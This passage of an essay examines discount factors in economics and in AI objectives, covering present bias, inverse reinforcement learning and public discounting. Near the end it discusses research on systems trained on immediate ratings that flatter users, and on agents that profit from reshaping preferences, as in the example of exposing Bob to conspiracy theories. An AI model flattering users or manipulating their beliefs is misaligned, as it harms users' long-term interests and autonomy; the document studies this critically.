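2. Dividing the later weight by the earlier one gives γ^d, which depends only on the gap d and not on t or s.

If Ana discounts exponentially and, a month ahead, prefers £110 on Friday to £100 on Thursday, she will still prefer the £110 on Thursday morning. Cohen and colleagues credit this result to Robert Strotz (1955). They also give the converse, that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Whether that makes exponential discounting rational is a separate question.

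The proof requires γ to stay the same. Frederick and colleagues note that a person who discounts at one constant rate today and another tomorrow is time-inconsistent, even though the weights are exponential on both days. The same applies to an agent whose engineers revise γ. If they lower it from 0.97 to 0.96 after the dry region has started to ration its groundwater, the agent abandons its plan and starts pumping.

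### Preferences that reverse

Many people change their minds as a reward gets closer. In the standard example, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The gap is one day in both pairs, so no value of γ produces both choices. Someone with a daily γ below 100/110, or about 0.909, would choose the $100 both times, and someone with a higher γ would choose the $110 both times.

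Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+kt), can produce the reversal. With k = 0.25 per day, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow reduces its value by a fifth, while delaying it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its value by less than 3 per cent.

Economists often use a simpler version, the quasi-hyperbolic model. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps away has a weight of βγ^t, where β is between 0 and 1. Every delayed reward loses the same fraction of its value, in addition to the exponential discounting. The table uses a β of 0.7, so this loss is 30 per cent.

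| Weights | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 per day | **100** | 99.0 | **4.24** | 4.20 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 per day | 100 | **109.9** | 97.0 | **106.6** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per day | **100** | 88.0 | 11.8 | **12.6** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, γ = 0.999 per day | **100** | 76.9 | 67.9 | **74.6** |

Bold type marks the preferred option in each pair. With the hyperbolic weights, the two rewards are equally attractive when the $100 is six days away, so the person plans to wait for the larger reward but switches to the $100 once it is less than six days away. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the person switches only when the $100 is available immediately.

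A constant γ can represent impatience but not present bias. Lowering it makes an agent more impatient at every date but never makes it reverse a plan. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting on the grounds that humans prefer immediate reward, which could describe either tendency, but their formula can represent only impatience. Fitting γ to present-biased choices gives absurd results. For example, an exponential discounter who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow must have a daily γ below 0.909, which gives welfare a year away less than a thousand-trillionth of the weight of welfare today.

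Reinforcement learning researchers still usually model people as exponential discounters, because the step-by-step rule for calculating a policy's value fails with hyperbolic weights. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects an AI system that decides when to nudge people towards a distant goal, such as completing a course of physical therapy. One common conversion turns a hyperbolic discount rate k into γ = e^(−k). If k is 0.25 per day, γ is about 0.78, and a reward 30 days away gets about 1/200 of its hyperbolic weight. Moore and colleagues derived a less extreme γ and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a system using it never misses a nudge that a hyperbolic discounter needs. In their simulations, exponential models outperformed hyperbolic ones when the system had to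 learn how its environment behaved. However, all the people were simulated, and the derived γ deliberately overstates their short-sightedness so that the system errs towards nudging too often, which makes it useful for that system but a poor estimate of a person's impatience.

### How estimates change with delay

The economist Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much money they would need after various delays to be as happy as with $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report the median answers. The yearly γ and k below follow from them, if one treats dollars as units of welfare:

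| Delay | As good as $15 now | Implied yearly γ | Implied k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
| One year | $50 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Ten years | $100 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

With exponential discounting, the γ column would be constant. Hyperbolic discounting predicts a rise, and researchers who fit both curves to such answers usually find that the hyperbola fits better. But in Thaler's data k falls by a factor of seven, so a hyperbola with a single k also fits badly.

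Most of the change in the discount factor happens at short delays. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the average discount factor from each of several dozen studies against the study's average delay, the discount factor rose with the delay. Once they removed the studies with delays of a year or less, the correlation almost vanished (−0.0026). This fits the quasi-hyperbolic model, in which the discount rate is constant after an initial drop. But the comparison is crude because the studies also differ in their rewards, participants and questions.

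The psychologist Daniel Read offered an explanation that involves no special treatment of the present. He measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods that make it up. The discount rate was about the same in all three periods, although hyperbolic discounting implies that it should fall from one to the next. Together, the three periods produced more discounting than the 24 months taken as a whole. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, over three such experiments, dividing the interval raised the total return people required by 40 per cent. In a representative sample of Germans, the yearly discount rate was about the same for the first six months as for the next six, but lower for the full year.

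In subadditive discounting, people discount more over an interval when it is divided into parts than when they consider it whole. No set of weights on dates can reproduce this pattern, because the weights for the parts must multiply to the weight for the whole, whatever the shape of the curve. If Read is right, some of the apparent evidence for hyperbolic discounting reflects the length of the interval in the question, and a designer could change the estimated γ by asking about months instead of years.

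### Amount, sign and wording

Estimates also depend on how much is at stake. In Thaler's study people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. These choices imply a yearly γ of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75 respectively. Cohen and colleagues call this size effect one of the most robust findings in the field. Diminishing returns to money do not obviously explain it, because if people spend each payment when they receive it, diminishing returns should make them demand proportionally more for waiting when the sums are large, and they demand less. The strength of the effect is less certain. The psychologist Gretchen Chapman found much smaller size effects when she measured and corrected for how people valued different sums.

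Losses produce a higher γ than gains. Thaler asked people how much more they would pay on an imagined traffic fine if they could delay it. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than their answers about receiving money. In many studies, a substantial share of people prefer to suffer a loss immediately, perhaps because they would dread it while they waited. Taken literally, this preference implies a γ above 1, which the alignment definition does not allow. Frederick and colleagues collected published estimates of γ, some as high as 1.06.

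This sign effect complicates applying a measured γ to public policy. Repairing the town's water main brings a loss first and gains later. An experiment on gains would give one γ and an experiment on fines a higher one, but the discounted sum uses the same γ for gains and losses. The formula contains only levels of welfare, with no reference point to separate the two.

The estimated discount factor depends even on the direction of the question. Frederick and Read asked some people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, which implies a yearly γ of 0.858 and a half-life of 4.5 years. They asked others what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, and the median answer was $50, which implies a yearly γ of 0.977 and a half-life of 30 years. In an experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would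 pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. When he asked separate groups to price a $100 restaurant voucher, those who could use it at once and those who had to wait six months gave similar prices, which implies almost no discounting.

### Snacks, juice and Greek letters

All of Thaler's questions concerned money. Experiments with things people consume on the spot show clearer signs of present bias. In one, Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let people choose a snack a week in advance and then, without warning, let them choose again when it was time to eat. They picked an unhealthy snack 51 per cent of the time in advance and 83 per cent of the time on the day. Another experiment gave thirsty participants a choice between squirts of juice five minutes apart. About 40 per cent chose the earlier squirt when it was available immediately,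 30 per cent when it was ten minutes away and 20 per cent when it was twenty minutes away. The gap was always five minutes, so a constant γ would have produced the same share each time.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested the same idea with choices about effort. For seven weeks, 102 participants at the University of California, Berkeley, did tedious tasks that each took just under a minute, either copying strings of blurry Greek letters or completing four rows of Tetris. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, so the choices affected when people worked but not when they were paid.

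In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at five exchange rates, with each task done in the second week replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. In the second week, they divided the tasks again at the same rates. They knew that exactly one of these decisions would count. An exponential discounter who has learned nothing new makes the same division both times. The participants assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to the second week when deciding a week ahead than when deciding on the day.

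Later in the experiment, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a commitment device that raised the chance that their advance decision would count instead of their decision on the day. When it was free, 59 per cent took it, and these were the people whose choices had shown present bias. Demand disappeared when participants had to pay for it. When participants divided sums of money between dates, the researchers found almost no present bias. The journal version, *Working over Time* (2015), reports the same contrast between effort and money. Cohen and colleagues give its estimates of β as 0.90 for effort and 0.97 for money.

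The choices made in advance show that most of the 10 per cent discount in the choices made on the day is a single drop between now and later. A researcher who saw only the choices made on the day might mistake the β of 0.90 for a weekly γ and conclude that participants discount by 10 per cent a week, which compounds to a weight of 0.4 per cent for welfare a year away.

The true drop may be larger, because only one decision counted and so no single choice was certain to have consequences. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of effort between two weeks, either two days in advance or when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when a consequence was both immediate and certain. If this result holds up, researchers underestimate present bias when they follow the usual practice of paying for one randomly chosen decision.

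### What money choices measure

The difference between money and effort has intensified a dispute about most of the evidence on discounting. More than 60 per cent of the empirical papers in Cohen and colleagues' literature search used choices between payments. Critics argue that we can learn little from such choices about how people weigh later welfare, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. In the standard economic model of saving, a 20-year-old who unexpectedly receives $100 spends about $5 more a year. Moving the payment by a month hardly changes when she enjoys it, so we can infer the interest rate available to her from her choice, but not her γ.

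Some evidence supports the critics. In one experiment, participants could take a cheque at once or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the smaller cheque waited more than two weeks to cash it. The economists Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens analysed a survey of 1,194 people in the United States between 1972 and 1974. The return that respondents required for waiting fell when their finances improved, but on average it rose by 35 percentage points over the period. Krupka and Stephens attribute the rise to inflation and tighter finances, since such a large change in people's underlying patience seems less likely.

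Choices between payments also depend on whether people trust the experimenter to pay later. Augenblick and colleagues report that reversals over money almost disappeared on average when researchers took care to make early and late payments equally reliable and convenient. In a Dutch experiment, 82 per cent of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but only 39 per cent did when both payments had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Doubt about payment can look exactly like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person has no time preference but thinks that a promise might fail at any moment, with a constant risk λ that she does not know. For her, the chance that the promise survives to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over the values of λ she considers possible. If these values follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is the hyperbolic function 1/(1+kt), as Moore and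 colleagues explain, following the biologist Peter Sozou.

Researchers who rely on money choices reply that people do not behave like the investors in the critics' model, because most estimated discount rates are far above market interest rates. Frederick and colleagues observe that borrowing limits cannot explain why someone with several thousand dollars in a bank account at 4 per cent would prefer $100 today to $150 in a year. In an experiment by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams, telling participants about outside interest rates and how to exploit them had only a small effect. A study of Danish adults also found that the data fitted best if people were assumed to spend payments when they received them. It measured how strongly the value of extra money diminishes and estimated a yearly discount rate of about 10 per cent, whereas an earlier Danish study that ignored this diminishing value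 had estimated 28 per cent. However, the later study also assumed that people spend gambling winnings at once, so it did not independently test whether people spend money immediately.

The reply shows that people ignore interest rates, but not that they discount welfare. They may prefer earlier money because of distrust or inflation, or because they expect to be richer later. Frederick and colleagues note that nearly all these influences raise the estimated discount rate, and suspect that many choices would imply much lower rates, "possibly even zero", if researchers could remove their effects. The critics have the better case for a designer who needs the weight on later welfare, and a γ derived from choices about money is probably too low.

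Experiments with food and drink usually find even steeper discounting than experiments with money, so they do not settle the size of the discount factor. Many are analyzed as if twice as much chocolate or soda were twice as good, which exaggerates the discount rate. The delays are also often so short that present bias dominates.

Economists can avoid artificial payments by estimating discount factors from household finances. They build a model of lifetime saving and look for the discounting that best reproduces real behaviour. One such study, which assumed exponential discounting, estimated a yearly rate of 5 per cent, or a γ of about 0.95. But a single γ has trouble explaining why many American households borrow on credit cards while they build up retirement savings and home equity, because the borrowing requires strong impatience about the present and the saving requires patience about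 the distant future. When David Laibson and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to such households, they estimated a yearly γ of 0.96 and a β of 0.50.

These long-run values are more plausible candidates for a public objective than any in Thaler's table, but they still include reasons for discounting that don't belong in one. A household may save less because its members might die before they can spend the money. Someone with no pure time preference and a 1 per cent yearly risk of death would discount next year's welfare by 1 per cent. The members of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's society never die, so a designer would have to remove the effect of mortality before using the estimate.

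### Differences between countries

A measured γ also depends on who answers. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) collected 13,629 responses in 61 countries for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. People in lower-income countries typically discounted more, mainly because they kept choosing immediate gains even when the delayed sums increased. This pattern did not appear in questions about losses. These results come from baseline questions, which usefully measure each person's indifference level but don't reliably reveal effects such as present bias. *Universal time preference*, which combines estimates from many studies, likewise finds high patience in English-speaking countries and in central and northern Europe.

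If a designer set γ separately for each country from choices about gains, poorer countries would get more short-sighted agents. People there might have chosen the immediate money because they needed it that week, and the utility functions should already include that need as part of their present welfare. If the designer used questions about losses instead, they would find no such difference between rich and poor countries.

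### Signs of a bad fit

Before using an estimate, a designer should calculate the yearly γ separately for several delays and several amounts. If the exponential form describes people's choices, the results should agree apart from random error. If γ rises or falls systematically with delay or amount, the estimate reflects something other than a constant weight on time.

When γ rises with delay, postponing both rewards by the same amount helps to identify the cause. If γ is low only when the sooner reward is immediate, present bias is the likely explanation. If postponing both rewards changes little but longer intervals between them still give a higher γ, the results look more like subadditive discounting. If γ rises with the size of the reward, the designer can first correct for the diminishing value of money, but this probably won't eliminate the rise. Estimates that follow the interest rate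 probably reflect the cost of borrowing.

The yearly discount factor implied by a group's average answers can drift upward as the delay grows even if every member discounts exponentially, so this drift does not prove that any individual discounts hyperbolically. Suppose that half of a group has a yearly γ of 0.9 and the other half 0.99. The group's average weight on welfare a year away is 0.945. Its average weight on welfare fifty years away is about 0.305, which corresponds to a yearly γ of 0.977, because the impatient half contributes almost nothing at that delay. The designer therefore has to check for drift within each person's answers before averaging.

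An estimate that changes with the delay can still describe choices similar to those that produced it, but extending it to longer delays is unsafe. From Thaler's one-year answer, a designer would get a γ of 0.30 and predict that people would want about $2.5 million in ten years in place of $15 today, when they actually asked for $100.

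## Recovering what people value from impatient behaviour

Experiments on impatience offer people rewards of known size, which leaves only the discounting to estimate. An agent that governs a society must also learn how much welfare each outcome brings, and citizens cannot rate every possible state of the world. It could instead infer their utilities from their choices. But a choice depends on both how much a person values an outcome and how heavily they discount it, and the agent observes only the choice.

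The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists have long done much the same thing under another name. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Discounting matters a great deal for choices about diets and pensions, though hardly at all for a trip that ends within the hour.

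To infer what people value from their behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn what they value into actions. In the most common model, a person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the discounted total of the reward that follows from the action and α measures how reliably the person picks the best action. People in this model usually do what is best for them but sometimes make random mistakes. Most algorithms calculate Q with a constant discount factor γ.

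### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Temptation pushes people in the same direction every time, so random slips are a poor description of it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of Alice, who is walking to lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical doughnut shops, one near her starting point and one on the way to the café. She takes the shortest route to the café, but when she reaches the doughnut shop on the way, she goes in.

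For example, suppose a doughnut gives Alice a welfare of 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later, while lunch at the café gives her nothing at first and 10 one step later. The nearer doughnut shop is five steps away in another direction, the one on her route is six steps away, and the café is eight steps away. She discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per step.

| Steps to the doughnut shop on her route | Value of a doughnut there | Value of lunch at the café |
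|---|---|---|
| 6 (start) | 0.68 | **1.00** |
| 4 | 1.00 | **1.25** |
| 3 | 1.30 | **1.43** |
| 2 | **1.83** | 1.67 |
| 1 | **3.00** | 2.00 |

At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 0.81 to her, so she sets out for the café. She changes her mind when she is two steps from the shop on her route.

No constant γ can explain this walk. An exponential discounter who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, and one who wanted the café lunch would have kept walking. An algorithm that assumes a constant γ has to treat part of the walk as a mistake. It can infer either that Alice wanted a doughnut and mistakenly took the longer route, or that she wanted the café lunch and mistakenly went into the doughnut shop. If she ends up in doughnut shops on most days, the easier explanation is that she wants doughnuts, and an agent that accepts it will order them for her.

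Evans and colleagues replaced the constant γ with hyperbolic discounting and allowed for two kinds of planner. A naive planner like Alice expects to go on weighing things as she does now. A sophisticated planner, Beth, knows that she will give in at the shop and plans around it. With the numbers above, Beth will take a detour to the café that avoids the shop if the walk is no more than ten steps, because at ten steps lunch is still worth 0.83 to her. If the walk takes eleven steps, she goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop. An observer would infer that she strongly prefers doughnuts, although the café lunch gives her 10 in total and the doughnut only 4.

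Their program models many possible people, who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their k, their type of planning and how often they make mistakes. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed steps, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either a naive planner or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut.

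In another test, the program was given one person's choices on three walks, two ending with doughnuts and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. (That version did not discount at all, but it would also have been time-consistent with a constant γ.) Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split, although people who only counted visits would have chosen doughnuts.

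Participants' explanations depended heavily on context. Those who had already seen the person choose the café on earlier days rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Those without that history more often suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer shop, or that Beth had been heading for a noodle bar that turned out to be closed. Because Alice and Beth are invented, all these tests compare the program's inferences with the judgements of human onlookers rather than with anyone's real values. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard. Their more general warning, which does not depend on the tests, is that a model may predict every cigarette a smoker lights and still be wrong about what the smoker values, if the smoker wishes to quit.

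### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even an algorithm that knows exactly how a person discounts cannot recover everything they value. Suppose that someone with a γ of 0.5 per day can either stay at home, which is worth 0, or do some activity that affects their welfare today and tomorrow. From how reliably they choose the activity, an algorithm works out that its discounted value to them is 1. Many different activities would fit:

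| Possible activity | Welfare today | Welfare tomorrow | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work that pays off | −4 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A mild pleasure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A party with a hangover | 6 | −10 | 1 | −3.5 |

The person behaves in the same way in all three cases, so more observations of the same choice won't tell the agent which one it is observing. This ambiguity does no harm if the agent also plans with a γ of 0.5. If it plans with a γ of 0.95, it should encourage the hard work and discourage the party, but it can't tell which of the two the person is choosing.

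The rows differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between the step into a state and the steps that follow, at the person's own discount rate. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that an exponential discounter's behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping, even if the algorithm is given γ and all the transition probabilities. This is because a choice shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

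Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extended this result to other forms of discounting. They first had to specify how a person whose preferences change over time behaves. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and keeps to the original plan of exercising. The same reward function therefore produces three different behaviours, whereas an exponential discounter would make the same choices under all three ways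 of planning.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people again determines rewards only up to a suitable version of potential shaping. Their broadest theorem concerns an agent that uses the learned rewards with a different discount function from the person's. Unless both discount functions shrink rewards by the same proportion over the first step, for every reward function there is another that would produce exactly the same behaviour in the person but a different optimal policy for the agent. This holds in almost any environment, since it requires only that some choice affects the chance of reaching some later state.

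For a hyperbolic discounter, the first step shrinks a reward to 1/(1+k) of its value. If k is 0.25 per day, the theorem therefore applies to an agent with any daily γ except 0.8. A γ of 0.8 is not safe either, because a companion theorem shows that some environments hide the difference unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that can occur. This is a problem for the most natural plan, which is to learn from people's actual behaviour and then govern with more patience than they show.

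The theorems assume that every sequence of choices ends after a bounded number of steps, and they prove only that a misleading rival exists, not that an algorithm will choose it. Outside knowledge can rule out many rivals, because we already know, for example, that people dislike hangovers and like being paid. Observing the same person in several environments also helps, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes in its review of earlier work.

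An algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor can also infer the wrong rewards. Suppose that the activity in the table is a party, and that the algorithm knows the party itself is worth 6 but wrongly assumes that the person has a γ of 0.95. To explain why the person keeps going, it has to conclude that the hangover is only −5.3, when it is really −10. An agent that plans with a γ of 0.95 will then value the party at 1 instead of −3.5 and encourage it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a wrong γ can lead to a reward function with the wrong optimal policy under any behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes the standard models. The proof concerns the worst case, however. Skalse and Abate's review also cites experiments in which inaccurate behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but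 the errors shrank as the models improved.

Economists can learn a person's discounting and rewards together if they find something that changes the person's future prospects without changing today's rewards, because the person's reaction then shows how much the future matters to them. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied this approach for sophisticated people with present bias. They found that such data usually determine the discount factors in principle, but that the factors are hard to estimate precisely because the data do not capture preference reversals well.

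### When a constant γ is good enough

Assuming a constant γ is less dangerous when the agent already knows what the person is trying to achieve. In Moore and colleagues' physical therapy study, an app decides when to remind a patient of a distant goal, such as returning to a favourite sport. The patient can head for the goal, which has a reward of 1, or for a nearer distraction with a smaller reward, such as television. After each reminder, the patient gives future rewards more weight for one step. The app can miss a needed reminder or send an unnecessary one, and Moore and colleagues treat a missed reminder as the more harmful error.

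Suppose that television is one step away, the goal is three steps away, and the patient discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. In this model a reward on the next step counts in full, so the goal is worth 1/3 to the patient. If television is worth 0.35, the patient chooses it and needs a reminder. An app that uses a γ of 0.6 calculates that the goal is worth 0.36, predicts that the patient will persevere and sends no reminder. An app that uses 0.5 calculates that the goal is worth 0.25 and sends one. But if television is worth only 0.3, the patient would persevere anyway, and the second app's reminder is unnecessary.

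From this position, the highest γ that never causes a missed reminder is the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58. The limit depends on the distances, and its lowest value over all positions is 1/(1+k), which is 0.5 here. Moore and colleagues recommend this lowest value. The older conversion, e^(−k), gives 0.37, which is also safe but leads to more unnecessary reminders. Moore and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each of the patient's actions has only one possible result and that the app treats each reminder as fully effective.

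The simulations relaxed these assumptions and covered 1,000 random environments. When the app had to learn the transition probabilities, the constant γ did better than the hyperbolic model. The hyperbolic model more accurately predicted how much the simulated patients valued their options, but it missed more of the reminders they needed. The constant γ also did better than a γ learned from the patient's behaviour, but this advantage shrank as the goal became more distant.

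A constant γ therefore works for this app because the designers had already decided that therapy was the goal, had an estimate of k and could tolerate too many reminders. An agent trying to learn what people value has no such decision to rely on. Moore and colleagues leave open whether some constant γ would also be adequate for inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate's theorems suggest that no constant γ would be adequate in every environment.

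### Ratings given at once

Chatbot developers mostly learn what people want from ratings rather than from long records of behaviour. People compare or score a system's responses, and developers train the system to produce responses that score well. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this favours immediate satisfaction over the user's longer-term interests, a problem they call alignment myopia. A student may give a high rating to an assistant that writes their essay, and a person in a quarrel may do the same for one that takes their side. Both give their ratings before the student's learning suffers or the quarrel gets worse.

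This is harder to correct than the mistake about Alice. Her walk gives some evidence of what she values, because she set out for the café. A rating given seconds after a response contains no information about what happened a month later, beyond what the user could foresee. Raising γ can't supply that information. An agent with a γ of 0.99 and a reward function learned from immediate ratings will plan over hundreds of conversations, but it will still be pursuing users' immediate satisfaction.

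Denton and colleagues draw a parallel with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Companies first optimised them for clicks and later for longer-term measures such as whether users kept coming back. But people also return to things they are addicted to, so the longer-term measures still measured engagement rather than welfare.

The evidence that immediate ratings cause lasting harm is still limited. Denton and colleagues only review other people's studies. One study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, which an immediate rating would have missed. But such effects are hard to trace to how developers trained a system, since using any capable tool may weaken a skill. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that training is the only cause. They want developers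 to collect evidence over months and years, but diaries and repeated surveys are expensive, and the results usually arrive after training has finished.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

A designer who corrects for temptation has to be willing to act against what people choose at the time, which can be paternalistic. Evans and colleagues treat Alice's undiscounted utilities as what she really values, but her behaviour can't confirm that assumption. She might decide on reflection that a doughnut now is worth some loss of health later, in which case her discounting is part of what she values. Denton and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own proposal. They note that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures, and they do not want developers to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed conception of welfare.

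Holding people to an earlier plan is easier to justify when they have asked for it. Some people do ask, but often without much conviction. In the Berkeley experiment on effort, interest in the commitment device vanished once participants had to pay for it.

Even an explicit request may not show what a person values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to the temptation she wanted protection from, or she may have changed her mind about how she wants to live. The definition of discounted social welfare can't represent such a change of mind, because it keeps each person's utility function fixed.

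Carroll and colleagues show that an agent has a reason to change a person's preferences if it judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, even though this solution seems respectful. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, so each later exposure scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the discounted value of converting him is −100 + 100γ/(1−γ), which is positive for any γ above 0.5 and is 1,800 when γ is 0.95. This value rises with γ, so a designer who raises γ to protect people's long-term interests can make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues also find that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people, so lowering γ is not a complete remedy.

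Judging everything by the person's initial preferences removes the reward for converting Bob. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep supplying those theories and may keep him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules for deciding which preferences count. Every rule either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many situations the agent could do nothing. They doubt that any single rule is correct, but observe that people manage without one when they help friends whose wishes change. A friend of the woman who wants fast food might ask what has changed since she gave the instruction. Her answer could help the friend tell whether she has a craving or has changed her mind, which would not be clear from her order alone.

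## Deciding whether later welfare should count for less

Even if a designer overcame all these difficulties and learned that a country's citizens discount their own later welfare at exactly 5 per cent a year, it would not follow that an agent governing them should do the same. People also misjudge risks, and we would not want an official to copy that. When Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify γ by the human preference for immediate reward, they rely on the unstated premise that public decisions should discount the future as individuals do.

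### From private impatience to public policy

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether later welfare should count for less. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, calls the two camps descriptivists and prescriptivists. Descriptivists set a discount rate from the preferences people state or reveal in their choices. Prescriptivists also draw on other considerations, such as moral theory.

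The economist Stephen Marglin took the descriptivist view in 1963, considering it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the body politic. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reports that Marglin rejected distrust of people's time preferences as "authoritarian". The philosopher Robert Goodin took the opposite view in 1982. He called time preference a disability and saw no more reason for public policy to reflect it than to reflect people's inability to think rationally about large numbers.

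Goodin assumes that impatience is a mistake. Marglin would dispute this, but his position gives the alignment definition less support than it seems to. He and the economist Otto Eckstein, who shared his view, thought that people want a lower discount rate for public projects than their private spending reveals. They therefore proposed combining market prices with evidence from politics. Thaler's questions about money and the experiments with snacks and juice measured only private choices, so even a follower of Marglin could not take a public γ from them.

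Marglin's view was also fairly new. Robinson shows that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham recognised people's impatience but thought government existed partly to counteract it. Hume thought impatience led people to break promises for small immediate benefits. John Stuart Mill, who generally trusted individuals to judge their own interests, made an exception for time preference. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou called the state "the trustee for unborn generations" and wanted it to protect natural resources from people's irrational discounting. Robinson dates the change to the 1930s and 1940s, when economists stopped trying to measure objective well-being and made satisfying people's existing preferences the goal. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's utility functions, which rank states by what each person prefers, follow this later tradition.

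### Counting every date alike

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued against pure time preference in 1874, writing that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who cures someone's headache. If the patient's circumstances are otherwise the same, the cure does not seem to be worth less because it happens in a later year. Ramsey's objection to discounting rested on the same idea. This argument appeals to intuition, so someone who lacks the intuition needs another reason to reject pure time preference.

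One such reason is what a discount rate does over long periods. In *The Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considers deaths from escaped radiation. At 5 per cent a year, one death now outweighs 1.05⁴⁰⁰ deaths in 400 years, or about 300 million. (Parfit's own figure is more than a billion, which is too high for a rate of 5 per cent, but the correction hardly helps his opponents.) Lower rates have much milder effects:

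| Discount rate | Deaths in 100 years that equal one now | In 200 years | In 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 54 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 20 | 386 |
| 5% | 132 | 17,300 | 299 million |

Parfit considers the argument that we should discount later welfare because predictions about the distant future are unreliable. For example, someone may invent a remedy for radiation sickness within four centuries. He accepts this as a reason to expect fewer deaths. But a discount rate also gives less weight to the deaths that do occur, and the chance of a remedy cannot justify that.

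Greaves describes another argument, from Tyler Cowen, based on the Pareto principle that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, perhaps because a clinic can store the embryo. She would be slightly happier in the next century, and everyone else would be equally well off either way, so the later life is better by the Pareto principle. An agent with a yearly γ of 0.95 would choose the earlier life unless the later one, a hundred years on, was about 170 times as good. Few real policies move a whole life without affecting anyone else, but in this case the agent denies Sarah a benefit and nobody gains.

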